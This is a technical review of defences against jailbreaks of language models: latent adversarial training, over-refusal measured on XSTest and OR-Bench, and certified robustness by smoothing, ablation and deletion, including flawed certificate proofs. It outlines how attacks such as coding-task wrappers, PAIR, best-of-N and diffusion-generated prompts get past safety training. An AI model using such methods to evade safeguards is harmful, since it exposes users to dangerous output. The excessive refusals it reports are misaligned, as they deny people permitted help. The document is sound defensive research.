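*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether training against one direction protects a model from others. Targeted training finds one perturbation per request in each round, always with the same sort of answer as the target, so the perturbations may all exploit the same weakness. Chen and colleagues instead searched for 512 directions at once, with no target answer. They looked for vectors at an early layer that cause large shifts at a later layer, and favored vectors whose shifts pointed in different directions. Some of these vectors made the model comply directly, while others made it answer in code,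 in another language or in character.

Qwen2.5-7B was more robust to this set of directions after targeted training than after plain refusal training, but it was still fairly vulnerable. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, so the variety of perturbations seems to matter more than their number.

### Which attacks still work

Later evaluations confirm that the training stops many attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested several defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six jailbreaks. Averaged over models and attacks, the success rate was about 28% for the original models, 4.5% after continuous adversarial training and 2.1% after latent adversarial training.

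PAIR, which rewrites requests in natural language, was the main exception. After latent adversarial training, it still succeeded on 15% of requests to Gemma-2-2B and 17.5% of those to Gemma-2-9B. Continuous adversarial training raised PAIR's success rate on Llama-2 from 11% to 31%.

Chen and colleagues found a larger gap with a jailbreak that wraps the request in a coding task. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, targeted latent adversarial training reduced the average score from 49.9 to 6.9 under GCG, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 under the coding attack. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B showed similarly small reductions under the coding attack. Training on the varied directions lowered the score under that attack to between 6 and 9 in all three models.

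The most damaging attack, described in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. The attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes prompts that would plausibly come before it. The attacker does not optimise these prompts against the target model, and they often work on several models.

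The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The last two columns show results for versions that Hu and colleagues trained on prompts from a diffusion model, the first without perturbations and the second with perturbed embeddings.

| Attack success rate | Original | Continuous training | Latent training | Diffusion prompts only | Diffusion prompts and perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
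| Plain request | 33% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 9% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| Random changes to the text (best-of-N) | 99% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Diffusion prompts | 98% | 88% | 94% | 23% | 32% |

Continuous and latent adversarial training completely stopped best-of-N, an attack that tries many random alterations of a request until one works, but hardly affected the diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts alone had the opposite result, and only the combination reduced both. The 32% in the last column may be optimistic for new kinds of natural prompt, because the training and test prompts were generated in the same way.

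Researchers still use latent adversarial training and have extended it to other goals. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses it to make models less sensitive to prompt wording, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains models to keep disagreeing with undesirable personality statements under perturbation. But the 2026 jailbreak evaluations use open models released in 2023 and 2024, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Their results are weak evidence about today's leading models, which are much more capable and have different safety training.

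### Does the ball cover real prompts?

The argument for latent adversarial training is that if a model refuses at every hidden state within distance r of a harmful request's own state, it will also refuse a jailbreak version of the request that produces a state within that distance. The reasoning is valid, but the model may not refuse at every state within that distance, and the jailbreak may produce a state outside it.

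The first condition is that the model refuses everywhere in the ball of radius r. Training cannot check every point. It uses the points that a short gradient search finds, typically after 10 or 16 steps, so the model may still comply elsewhere in the ball. Chen and colleagues' results for other directions suggest that this happens.

The second condition is that the ball contains the states that jailbreaks produce. One obstacle is that the perturbation changes the hidden states of existing tokens but adds no tokens, so the ball can contain only states from prompts with the same number of tokens as the original request. If a request has 20 tokens, h and every other point in the ball are lists of 20 vectors. A jailbreak version with 60 tokens produces a list of 60 vectors, which is outside the ball however large r is.

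Hu and colleagues found that a larger radius is not enough. They set no length limit in their continuous adversarial training and restricted the attack only by the number of search steps, but the diffusion prompts still succeeded 88% of the time. Their explanation is that adversarial training handles the worst case near each training prompt but doesn't cover the variety of prompts people can write.

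Their other results fit this explanation. As they increased the number of diffusion prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour stopped 78% of the attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped only 39%.

The inference is therefore not guaranteed to hold, but the training clearly helps against attacks outside the ball. GCG usually adds a string of tokens to the request, so its prompts are also outside the ball, yet its success rate fell from 39% to 4% after continuous adversarial training. The model must have learned something more general than refusal at the points it saw. Perhaps the training moves the boundary between refusing and complying away from harmful requests in many directions, including those that token searches exploit. A request disguised as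 a coding task may rely on a different weakness, such as the model's failure to recognise the request as harmful.

Attack success rates alone cannot show whether the radius is the main problem. A more direct test would measure how far the hidden states of jailbreaks are from those of the plain requests, at a token position that both prompts share, such as the last one. If jailbreaks inside the radius failed and those outside it succeeded, the radius would be the main problem. If both succeeded equally often, the problem would be the search or the choice of training prompts.

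### Refusing harmless requests

The ball can also include the hidden states of harmless requests. If a harmful request and a harmless one have hidden states 5 apart, and r is 6, the search can reach the harmless request's exact state, and the training then teaches the model to refuse there. The benign loss counteracts this only if its data include harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and ordinary chat data may contain few of these.

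XSTest is a collection of prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. Coalson and Hong measured how often models answered 50 of them.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 26% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98% | 40% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 98% | 86% |

Latent adversarial training made every model refuse more of these prompts. Chen and colleagues found the same on OR-Bench, a larger set of similar prompts, where refusals rose from 5.6% to 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.0% to 38.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 1.2% to 4.7% for Mistral-7B.

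These costs hardly appeared in 2024, when Sheshadri and colleagues reported that Llama-3-8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after training. Their harmless requests resembled harmful ones only in style, so a model could pass the test by recognising that the subject was innocent. The requests in XSTest and OR-Bench are also close to harmful ones in subject.

The higher refusal rates are consistent with a ball that contains harmless requests, but they could have other causes. Refusal training without perturbations reduced compliance even further in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so perturbations aren't needed to make a model too cautious. The wording of the training data is another possible cause. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained models could refuse requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story", but accept the same requests when they began with "Could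 you please". The models treated harmful requests the same way, so they had partly learned to refuse based on phrasing.

Two of the newer methods address the problem during training. Chen and colleagues also perturb harmless prompts, and penalise the model if its answers differ from the original model's. If the balls around a harmful and a harmless request overlap, this penalty pushes the model to tell them apart. Refusal rates on OR-Bench were 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.5% for Llama-3-8B, well below those for targeted training but still about twice those of the original models. Part of the improvement may come from the training data, which included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts.

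Coalson and Hong find a direction in the hidden states that controls refusal, remove that component completely rather than perturbing the states within a ball, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this for ten rounds, each time removing all the directions found so far. After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When each training round removed only the latest direction, the same test raised it to 97%. The full method reduced average attack success to 1.6%, slightly lower than with latent adversarial training, and Llama-3-8B still answered 92% of the XSTest prompts. The training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, so the 92% figure may not carry over to other kinds of harmless requests.

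## What does a robustness certificate in embedding space prove?

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's output stays the same at every point in a region of embedding space, whereas latent adversarial training checks only the points that a gradient search finds. One kind of proof uses a Lipschitz bound on the classifier. Another uses randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Neither proves that the vectors in the region share a meaning, or that any of them correspond to a sentence.

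### From a Lipschitz bound to a safe radius

Suppose a filter computes a score s(v) for each embedding v and blocks the text if the score is positive. If s has the Lipschitz constant L, moving the vector by a distance r changes the score by at most L·r. The decision therefore stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = |s(v)| / L

The numerator is the margin, which is how far the score is from the decision threshold. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the safe radius is 0.5. For a linear score w·v + b, the smallest valid L is |w|, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

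For a deep network, the product of the layers' constants quickly becomes too large to be useful. With the bound of 1,024 from the earlier ten-layer example, a margin of 2 certifies a radius of only 0.002, even if the true safe radius is much larger. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes global Lipschitz bounds as very loose for expressive networks. A bound that holds only near v could be tighter, but the paper notes that computing the exact local constant is intractable for general networks.

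### Why attention has no global bound

A more basic problem for transformers is that their attention layers, which mix information between tokens, have no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer multiplies each token's hidden state by two weight matrices to get a query and a key. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. The output for that token is an average over all the tokens, using these weights.

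Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite constant bounds this operation. A version with one number per token shows why. Let the weight that token i gives to token j be proportional to exp(xᵢ·xⱼ). If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. A slight increase in xᵢ shifts weight towards the larger tokens, and the output moves faster if the tokens are further apart. With N tokens, the rate of change at xᵢ = 0 is

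(variance of the tokens) + 1/N

The rate is 67 for the values 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. It has no upper limit because the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart.

A bound does exist if the inputs stay within a fixed range, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that it grows with input size and sequence length. Normalising hidden states before each layer limits their size, but it also magnifies differences between very small states, because it divides each state by a measure of its size.

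Another option is to redesign attention. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. This version has a global bound if queries and keys share a weight matrix, but sharing it makes the model perform worse. The bound also grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N · log N. With the same weights, it is more than 30 times as large for 1,000 tokens as for 10, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

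*LipsFormer* (2023), a design for image models, uses cosine similarity instead, which allows separate matrices for queries and keys as long as the weights are bounded. It also limits how fast the bound grows with depth by scaling down the update that each block adds. If each of m blocks has an update with a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, and each update is multiplied by 1/m, the bound for the whole network is at most e^κ. With κ = 1, that is at most about 2.7 at any depth, compared with 2^m without the scaling. But in a network of 72 blocks, each block then adds only 1/72 of its original update.

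### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no bound on the network. It starts from any classifier f and defines a new one, g. The label g(v) is the one that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate is added to v. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label for every perturbation shorter than

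R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA, so the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies around v with the cloud around v + δ. The clouds overlap, so f's outputs on them cannot be completely different. Suppose f gives label A to 90% of the first cloud. The worst case is the classifier that also does this but gives A to the smallest possible share of the second cloud. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along any single direction, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies 1.28σ, or 0.32, from v. Moving the cloud 0.2 towards the boundary reduces A's share from 90% to 68%, and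 moving it 0.32 reduces the share to 50%, where the majority label can change.

No one can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because f might be this worst-case classifier. A particular f may be more stable than the certificate guarantees.

The two kinds of proof are closely related because the noise provides a Lipschitz bound that the network itself lacks. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability of a label gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. In the example, the margin is 1.28 and the constant is 4, so the margin divided by the constant is again 0.32.

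In practice, pA has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for pA, accepting a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ. Certifying each image took 110 seconds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

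They certified correct labels for 49% of the ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by about 3% of the range each. Certifying larger radii required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote g. A developer who certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee for the deployed system.

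A safety filter can also use a threshold other than a majority. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, consider a filter that flags an input as unsafe if the share of noisy copies judged unsafe exceeds a threshold τ. The certified radius for a flagged input is then

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius in the example from 0.32 to 0.64 without changing the underlying classifier. But the filter now also flags harmless inputs if more than a tenth of their noisy copies look unsafe. A larger certified radius can therefore come from a more cautious rule instead of a more stable model.

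Delattre and colleagues also show that separate certificates for an image and its caption do not combine into a guarantee for a decision that depends on both. An attacker who stays within both limits may still change that decision. Their joint certificate uses Gaussian noise for the image and a different kind of noise for the text, because token edits are discrete.

### Certified radii and distances between sentences

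The noise needed to certify an embedding can be much longer than the embedding itself. For a vector of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 8. Reducing σ to 0.02 shortens the noise to 0.64, but it also reduces the certified radius to 0.026 for pA = 0.9, and to at most 0.076 with 100,000 samples. The polar bear sentence and its paraphrase were 0.60 apart under gte-base-en-v1.5. Certifying that radius with the same number of samples would require a σ of about 0.16, and the noise would then be five times as long as the vector.

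A classifier can still work with that much noise, because only the noise along the directions it uses can change its decision. Cohen and colleagues showed that smoothing a linear classifier changes none of its decisions, and that the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing a classifier with a more complicated boundary may remove distinctions it needs. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may not label noisy ones correctly.

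Even a large radius does not guarantee robustness to rewording, because the certificate does not limit how far an edit can move a text's embedding. If paraphrase closeness held with constant L, a certificate of radius R for a text x would cover every text y whose distance in meaning d(x, y) was less than R/L. But the certificate does not provide L, and it is not evidence of neighbour agreement either.

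### How many sentences does a region contain?

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, measured how much this embedding gap matters in practice. They trained small classifiers as filters in front of a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so the chatbot can disclose that they are. The other recognises medical queries, so the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. In the first experiments, each classifier's input is a sentence vector of 30 numbers.

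They used verifiers instead of adding noise. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a classifier gives every point in a region the same label. ERAN calculates approximate limits on the output of each unit in the classifier, so it sometimes fails to prove a true statement. Marabou reasons about the network exactly, and it completed the proof for more regions.

They drew a cube around the vector of each training sentence in the target class, allowing every coordinate to change by up to 0.005 or 0.05. They then generated new sentences by adding typing errors, deleting words and making similar changes, and counted how many had vectors inside at least one cube. For the medical queries, they also used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences.

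The last row of the table covers boxes fitted to altered versions of each sentence. The proof rates are from ERAN, for classifiers that had no adversarial training.

| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ±0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
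| Cube, ±0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, because the 989 cubes around medical queries contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. The larger cubes contained 3,194 of them, but ERAN could verify few of those cubes.

To make a box, Casadio and colleagues embedded a sentence and several altered versions of it, rotated the axes to fit the data, and took the smallest box that contained all the embeddings. The boxes around robot questions had almost the same average volume as the larger cubes but contained more new sentences, and Marabou verified 11.7% of them, compared with 1.8% of the cubes. The shape of a region therefore matters as well as its size. A box is still a crude fit, since in 30 dimensions it has over a billion corners, and each of these boxes was fitted to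 only seven sentences.

The team also used adversarial training, searching each box for the point that the classifier handled worst and training the classifier on it. This further raised Marabou's proof rate, from 11.7% to 45.1% for robot questions and from 61.6% to 82.2% for medical queries, while accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell by about one percentage point. Adding altered sentences to the training data without this search reduced the medical rate to between 38% and 50%, so the improvement came from the search for a worst case, as in latent adversarial training.

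The columns for new sentences count every region, including those that the verifier failed to prove, so the share of new robot questions with a guarantee may be lower than 47.7%. In a later experiment, which also used rephrasings by the language model Vicuna, the team counted only verified regions. For the best classifier, these contained 70.6% of the altered medical queries and 21.7% of the altered robot questions. These figures may still be too high for real users, because the same kinds of alteration produced both the test sentences and the regions.

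### Proved regions with the wrong sentences inside

A verified region can also contain sentences that belong to the other class. One of the robot questions is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the listener is a robot. If the region around the original contains the rephrasing, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies the rephrasing.

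Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and measure it as the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence from another class. It was above zero in five of twelve experiments, all on robot questions, but never exceeded 0.09%, or about three of 3,400 regions. The wrong-class sentences included "You a liar", an altered version of "Are you a liar".

This measure probably misses the kind of error in the Vicuna example. It checks whether altered versions of sentences from the other class fall inside a region. Vicuna's sentence is an altered version of a robot question, so it helps define the region and doesn't count as an error. Two annotators checked 50 Vicuna rephrasings of robot questions and judged that 20% and 24%, respectively, no longer had the right label. With four rephrasings per sentence and a 20% error rate, about 59% of the regions would contain at least one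 mislabelled rephrasing if the errors were independent. The true figure is uncertain, partly because the annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. The team reduced the problem by discarding rephrasings whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less, but a rephrasing can pass this filter and still change the question.

The consequences of an error depend on what the certified label means. In these filters, a harmless question inside a verified region gets an unnecessary disclosure or a refusal to give medical advice, which Casadio and colleagues consider tolerable. If the certified label were "safe", the same error would let a dangerous request through, and the proof would guarantee that the filter always does so.

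The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the model that produces the embeddings. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifier they used can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while even the base version of BERT has about 110 million. They therefore propose a verified filter that sits in front of the chatbot and could send critical questions to a system with fixed rules.

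### When the certified radius is too large

A larger radius protects against more perturbations, but it can force a classifier to give wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits whose correct label changed within the certified radius.

For each digit, their algorithm found an image of a different digit, rotated and shifted it to line up with the original, and moved the original's pixels towards it by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

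The certified model kept the original label on 96% of the algorithm's images, regardless of how people now labelled them. Other robust models had the same problem. On the algorithm's successful images, two models designed to resist perturbations agreed with the new human label 18% and 8% of the time, compared with 51% for a model with no defence. When the researchers trained models with increasing radii, agreement with people fell.

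Ordinary accuracy tests miss this failure because they include few such in-between cases. A model can then rely on a feature that happens to predict the label in the collection and is hard to change with small perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in this collection but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

Let ε* be the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different correct label. If the classifier labels x correctly and the certified radius is larger than ε*, the classifier must be wrong somewhere in the ball. If the radius is smaller, some inputs with the same label as x may lie outside the ball, where the certificate does not protect them. A ball can rule out both errors only if the distance is aligned with the labels, which means that for every x,

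|x − x₁| < |x − x₂| whenever x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ has a different one

If a distance placed every input that shares x's label closer to x than any other input, some radius around x would cover exactly the inputs with that label. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

Ordinary distance between images does not meet this condition. In one of their examples, a change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. A classifier certified at that radius would still have to label the image a goldfinch after either change.

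Embeddings can fail it too, since most of the models Cao tested placed the polar bear sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase. This is a problem for a classifier that separates articles claiming a link from those denying one, but not for one that only detects the subject, because all three sentences have the same subject and so the same label. The same radius in the same embedding model can therefore be too large for one classifier and acceptable for another.

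Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by rotating and shifting the training images, which encourages a model to rely on features that these changes don't affect. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended model.

Developers can use labelled examples to detect some radii that are too large. The distance from a text to the nearest known text with a different label is an upper limit on ε*, so any larger radius must include a wrong answer. A smaller radius may still be too large, because a text with a different label that is missing from the collection could be closer.

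## Can robustness be certified for changes to the text itself?

A certificate can cover a number of edits to a text instead of a distance between vectors. Every point in the certified region is then a text that someone could type, which removes the embedding gap. Valid certificates of this kind cover about a dozen edits at best, and often only one or two. Two recent methods report larger or tighter guarantees that their proofs don't support.

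Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that certificates based on noise in embedding space usually guarantee nothing about inserting, deleting or replacing even one word.

### Lists of permitted synonyms

One approach gives each word a list of permitted replacements and proves that no combination of them changes the classifier's decision. If a sentence has ten words with five alternatives each, the proof covers 6¹⁰ texts, or about 60 million. It can cover a sentence in which every word has been replaced, but not one with a word added or removed.

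The certified region is only as good as the lists, and researchers often build these from embeddings by taking each word's nearest neighbours. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined such lists, which attackers also use. It sorts proposed replacements into words with the right sense, words with the wrong sense, other forms of the same word, and antonyms. The replacements for "on" included "toward", "days", "dated" and the French "sur" from one set of word vectors, and "off" from a method based on BERT's predictions.

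Both kinds of embedding error carry over to the proof. Where neighbour agreement fails, the list contains words that change the meaning, and the classifier has to ignore that change to be certified. The list also omits real synonyms where paraphrase closeness fails, so an attacker can use them without violating the proof. Small errors add up over a sentence, so if one of the five alternatives for each word is wrong, 84% of the 60 million texts contain at least one wrong word.

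### Hiding most of the text

Random ablation needs no lists. It hides most of the input at random, uses a classifier to label the rest, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed it for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, and the same argument applies to tokens.

Suppose a text has N tokens, each vote sees k of them, and an attacker replaces R tokens. Compare a vote on the original text with a vote on the altered text that sees the same k positions. If none of the altered tokens is visible, the classifier receives identical inputs and gives the same label. The probability of this is

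P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The other votes, a share of 1 − P, could all change. The share of votes for any label therefore moves by at most 1 − P. If the winning label has a share pA and there are only two labels, the decision is safe when

pA > 0.5 + (1 − P)

The top class's probability pA can fall by up to 1 − P and the runner-up's probability pB can rise by up to the same amount, so the same condition in terms of the margin is pA − pB > 2(1 − P).

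The next table applies the formula to a text of 100 tokens, 20 of which an attacker has replaced.

| Tokens visible to each vote | P | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.40 | impossible |

With three visible tokens, the classifier must be right about 99% of the time. With four, even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness, because more than half of the votes might be based on text that includes an altered token. If one token is altered and each vote uses k of the N tokens, the probability P that a vote excludes the altered token is 1 − k/N, so a certificate is possible only if each vote uses less than half of the text.

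The method works best when the evidence is redundant. On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi showed the classifier only 45 of the 784 pixels at a time. The majority vote was still right for about 97% of the images, and the median certificate covered changes to any eight pixels. A digit's shape is recognisable from many different samples of pixels, but three random words from a request may give little indication of whether it is harmful.

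### Deleting words

Ablation compares texts of equal length, so it doesn't cover added or removed words. Random deletion does, because it leaves no gaps where words were deleted. "Send the money today" and "Send the money to me today" can both be reduced to "Send money", and a classifier given only those two words can't determine which text they came from.

If each word disappears with probability q, all R replaced words disappear with probability q^R. This probability takes the place of P in the two-label condition. Inserting or removing R words is no harder to certify than replacing R words. With q = 0.9, six replaced words all disappear 53% of the time and seven all disappear 48% of the time, so no certificate can cover more than six edits. To certify six, the classifier must be right about 97% of the time when it sees only a tenth of the text.

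Huang and colleagues raised this limit for long texts by making the deletion rate depend on length. In one setting, AdaptDel deletes 90% of the words in texts of up to about 230 words. For longer texts, it raises the rate so that about 23 words remain on average. A 460-word text loses 95% of its words, which raises the limit from 6 edits to 13. A variant, AdaptDel+, uses training data to choose how many words to keep for each range of lengths.

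The table shows the average number of certified edits, counting misclassified texts as zero. The classifiers are versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy, no deletion → AdaptDel+ | Edits, fixed 90% deletion | Edits, AdaptDel | Edits, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69% → 56% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
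| IMDB film reviews, two ratings | 231 | 93% → 88% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Spam | 228 | 98% → 97% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99% → 95% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ certifies more than four times as many edits for spam as for film reviews, although the texts are about equally long. This is probably because signs of spam occur throughout an email, while a reviewer's verdict may depend on a few phrases.

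The paper's headline improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" is in the number of texts in the certified region. Each further edit multiplies that number by roughly ten million, since it can put any word in the vocabulary at any position. Thirty orders of magnitude therefore amount to four or five more edits, and nearly all of the additional texts contain random words that no one would write.

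### A condition that its own proof contradicts

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ablation to Llama-3-8B. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides a random part of the user's message but never the system prompt or the chat template. A majority vote then decides whether to refuse. They also fine-tuned the model to judge requests from fragments.

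They recommend keeping 70% of the user's tokens. At that setting, they report certificates with a mean of 14.6 edits and a median of 8, far more than other methods achieve for safety decisions. Their theorem declares a decision safe if

pA − pB > 1 − 2P

The ablation bound requires a margin of 2 − 2P, which is 1 larger than the margin in the theorem. The paper's proof also arrives at 2 − 2P, but then wrongly states that substituting the formula for P gives the theorem. A later approximation in the paper uses the larger margin.

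A three-token text shows that the printed condition is wrong. If each vote depends on one token and the three possible votes are "refuse", "refuse" and "comply", the margin is 1/3. For one altered token, P is 2/3, so the printed condition requires a margin above −1/3 and certifies the decision. But an attacker can change the majority by altering one of the tokens that led to "refuse" so that its vote becomes "comply".

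The certificate is therefore invalid. At the recommended setting, P is 0.3 for a single edit, so the correct condition requires a margin above 1.4, but no margin can exceed 1. The next table compares the reported medians with the largest radius that the correct condition could allow, even for a unanimous vote on a very long prompt.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
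|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The printed condition doesn't explain the reported radii either. Cheng and colleagues estimated pA from 100,000 votes, so if all the votes agree, the lower confidence limit on pA is about 0.99993. At 70% retention, even the printed condition then allows at most seven edits, fewer than the reported median.

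The proof also assumes that the original and altered prompts have the same length, but the paper's threat model includes insertions, and GCG, one of the attacks it tests, usually adds a suffix. The method may still be useful as an uncertified defence, since it reduced GCG's measured success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result does not depend on the theorem, but it covers only the attacks the team tried.

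### Filling the gaps with synonyms

Hiding words leaves a sentence that doesn't look like ordinary text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps with similar words. A language model first reduces the text to its most important words. The method then hides some of these at random and replaces them with synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, or with neighbours in an embedding space. It embeds the resulting sentences, groups them by similarity, and counts only the votes from the largest group.

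With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the reported radii averaged 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on mathematical word problems. A version of plain masking averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts.

These figures depend on an assumption that an attacker can break. Wang and colleagues multiply the possible change in votes, 1 − P, by a factor γ, which they set approximately equal to pA. Setting γ this way assumes that a vote's label is independent of whether its input includes an altered word. But an attacker can choose which words to alter, and would choose those that support the correct label.

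Suppose, as a simplified case without synonyms, that a text has 100 words, each vote is based on one word, and 70 of the words lead to the correct label. The ablation bound certifies the label against changes to 19 words, and the CluCERT condition with γ = 0.7 certifies it against changes to 28. But an attacker who alters 28 of the 70 supporting words can reduce the correct label's share of the votes to 42%, which overturns the decision.

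The synonyms cause a separate problem because the proof assumes that an altered word has no effect on a vote that hides it. The method replaces the hidden word with a synonym, so altering the word can change its replacement. If someone changes "good" to "bad", the replacement may be "poor" instead of "fine". The grouping step can spread the effect further, because changing some sentences may change which group is largest.

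The radius also applies to the shortened text, not the text the user wrote. Changing one word of the original could lead the language model to keep a different set of words, which might differ from the first in several places. Wang and colleagues present certifying the shortened text as a way to focus on its core meaning, but a user can edit only the original.

Embeddings therefore supply some of this method's replacement words and determine which votes count. If an embedding model places a sentence close to its negation, the largest group can contain both.

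For math word problems, even a radius of one word can be too large. The certificate is meant to cover replacing any word, including a number, but changing "3 boxes" to "5 boxes" usually changes the correct answer.

### Certificates for safety filters

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculated certificates for language models that act as safety detectors. Their method can create noisy copies of a text by randomly replacing tokens as well as by hiding them. For each possible copy, it compares how likely the original text and an altered text are to produce it. The worst possible detector flags the copies that the original produces often and the altered text produces rarely. Finding that detector is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the best set of items that fits within a limited capacity.

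For a detector based on GPT-4o, the certificates covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in a harmful request from AdvBench. For one based on Llama-3-8B, they covered an average of 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a reserved region at the end. The second task is easier because the noise affects only that region, so the detector always receives the request intact.

Delattre and colleagues combined random token replacement with Gaussian noise on images. They tested the method on memes whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful together, so the detector, LLaVA-Guard, has to use both. The averages below cover about 100 memes for which at least one of the methods could certify any robustness, so they would be lower for the whole collection.

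| Certificate | Image radius | Tokens added at the end | Tokens changed anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 | – |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 | 1.02 |
| Text and image | 3.76 | 3.07 | 0.33 |

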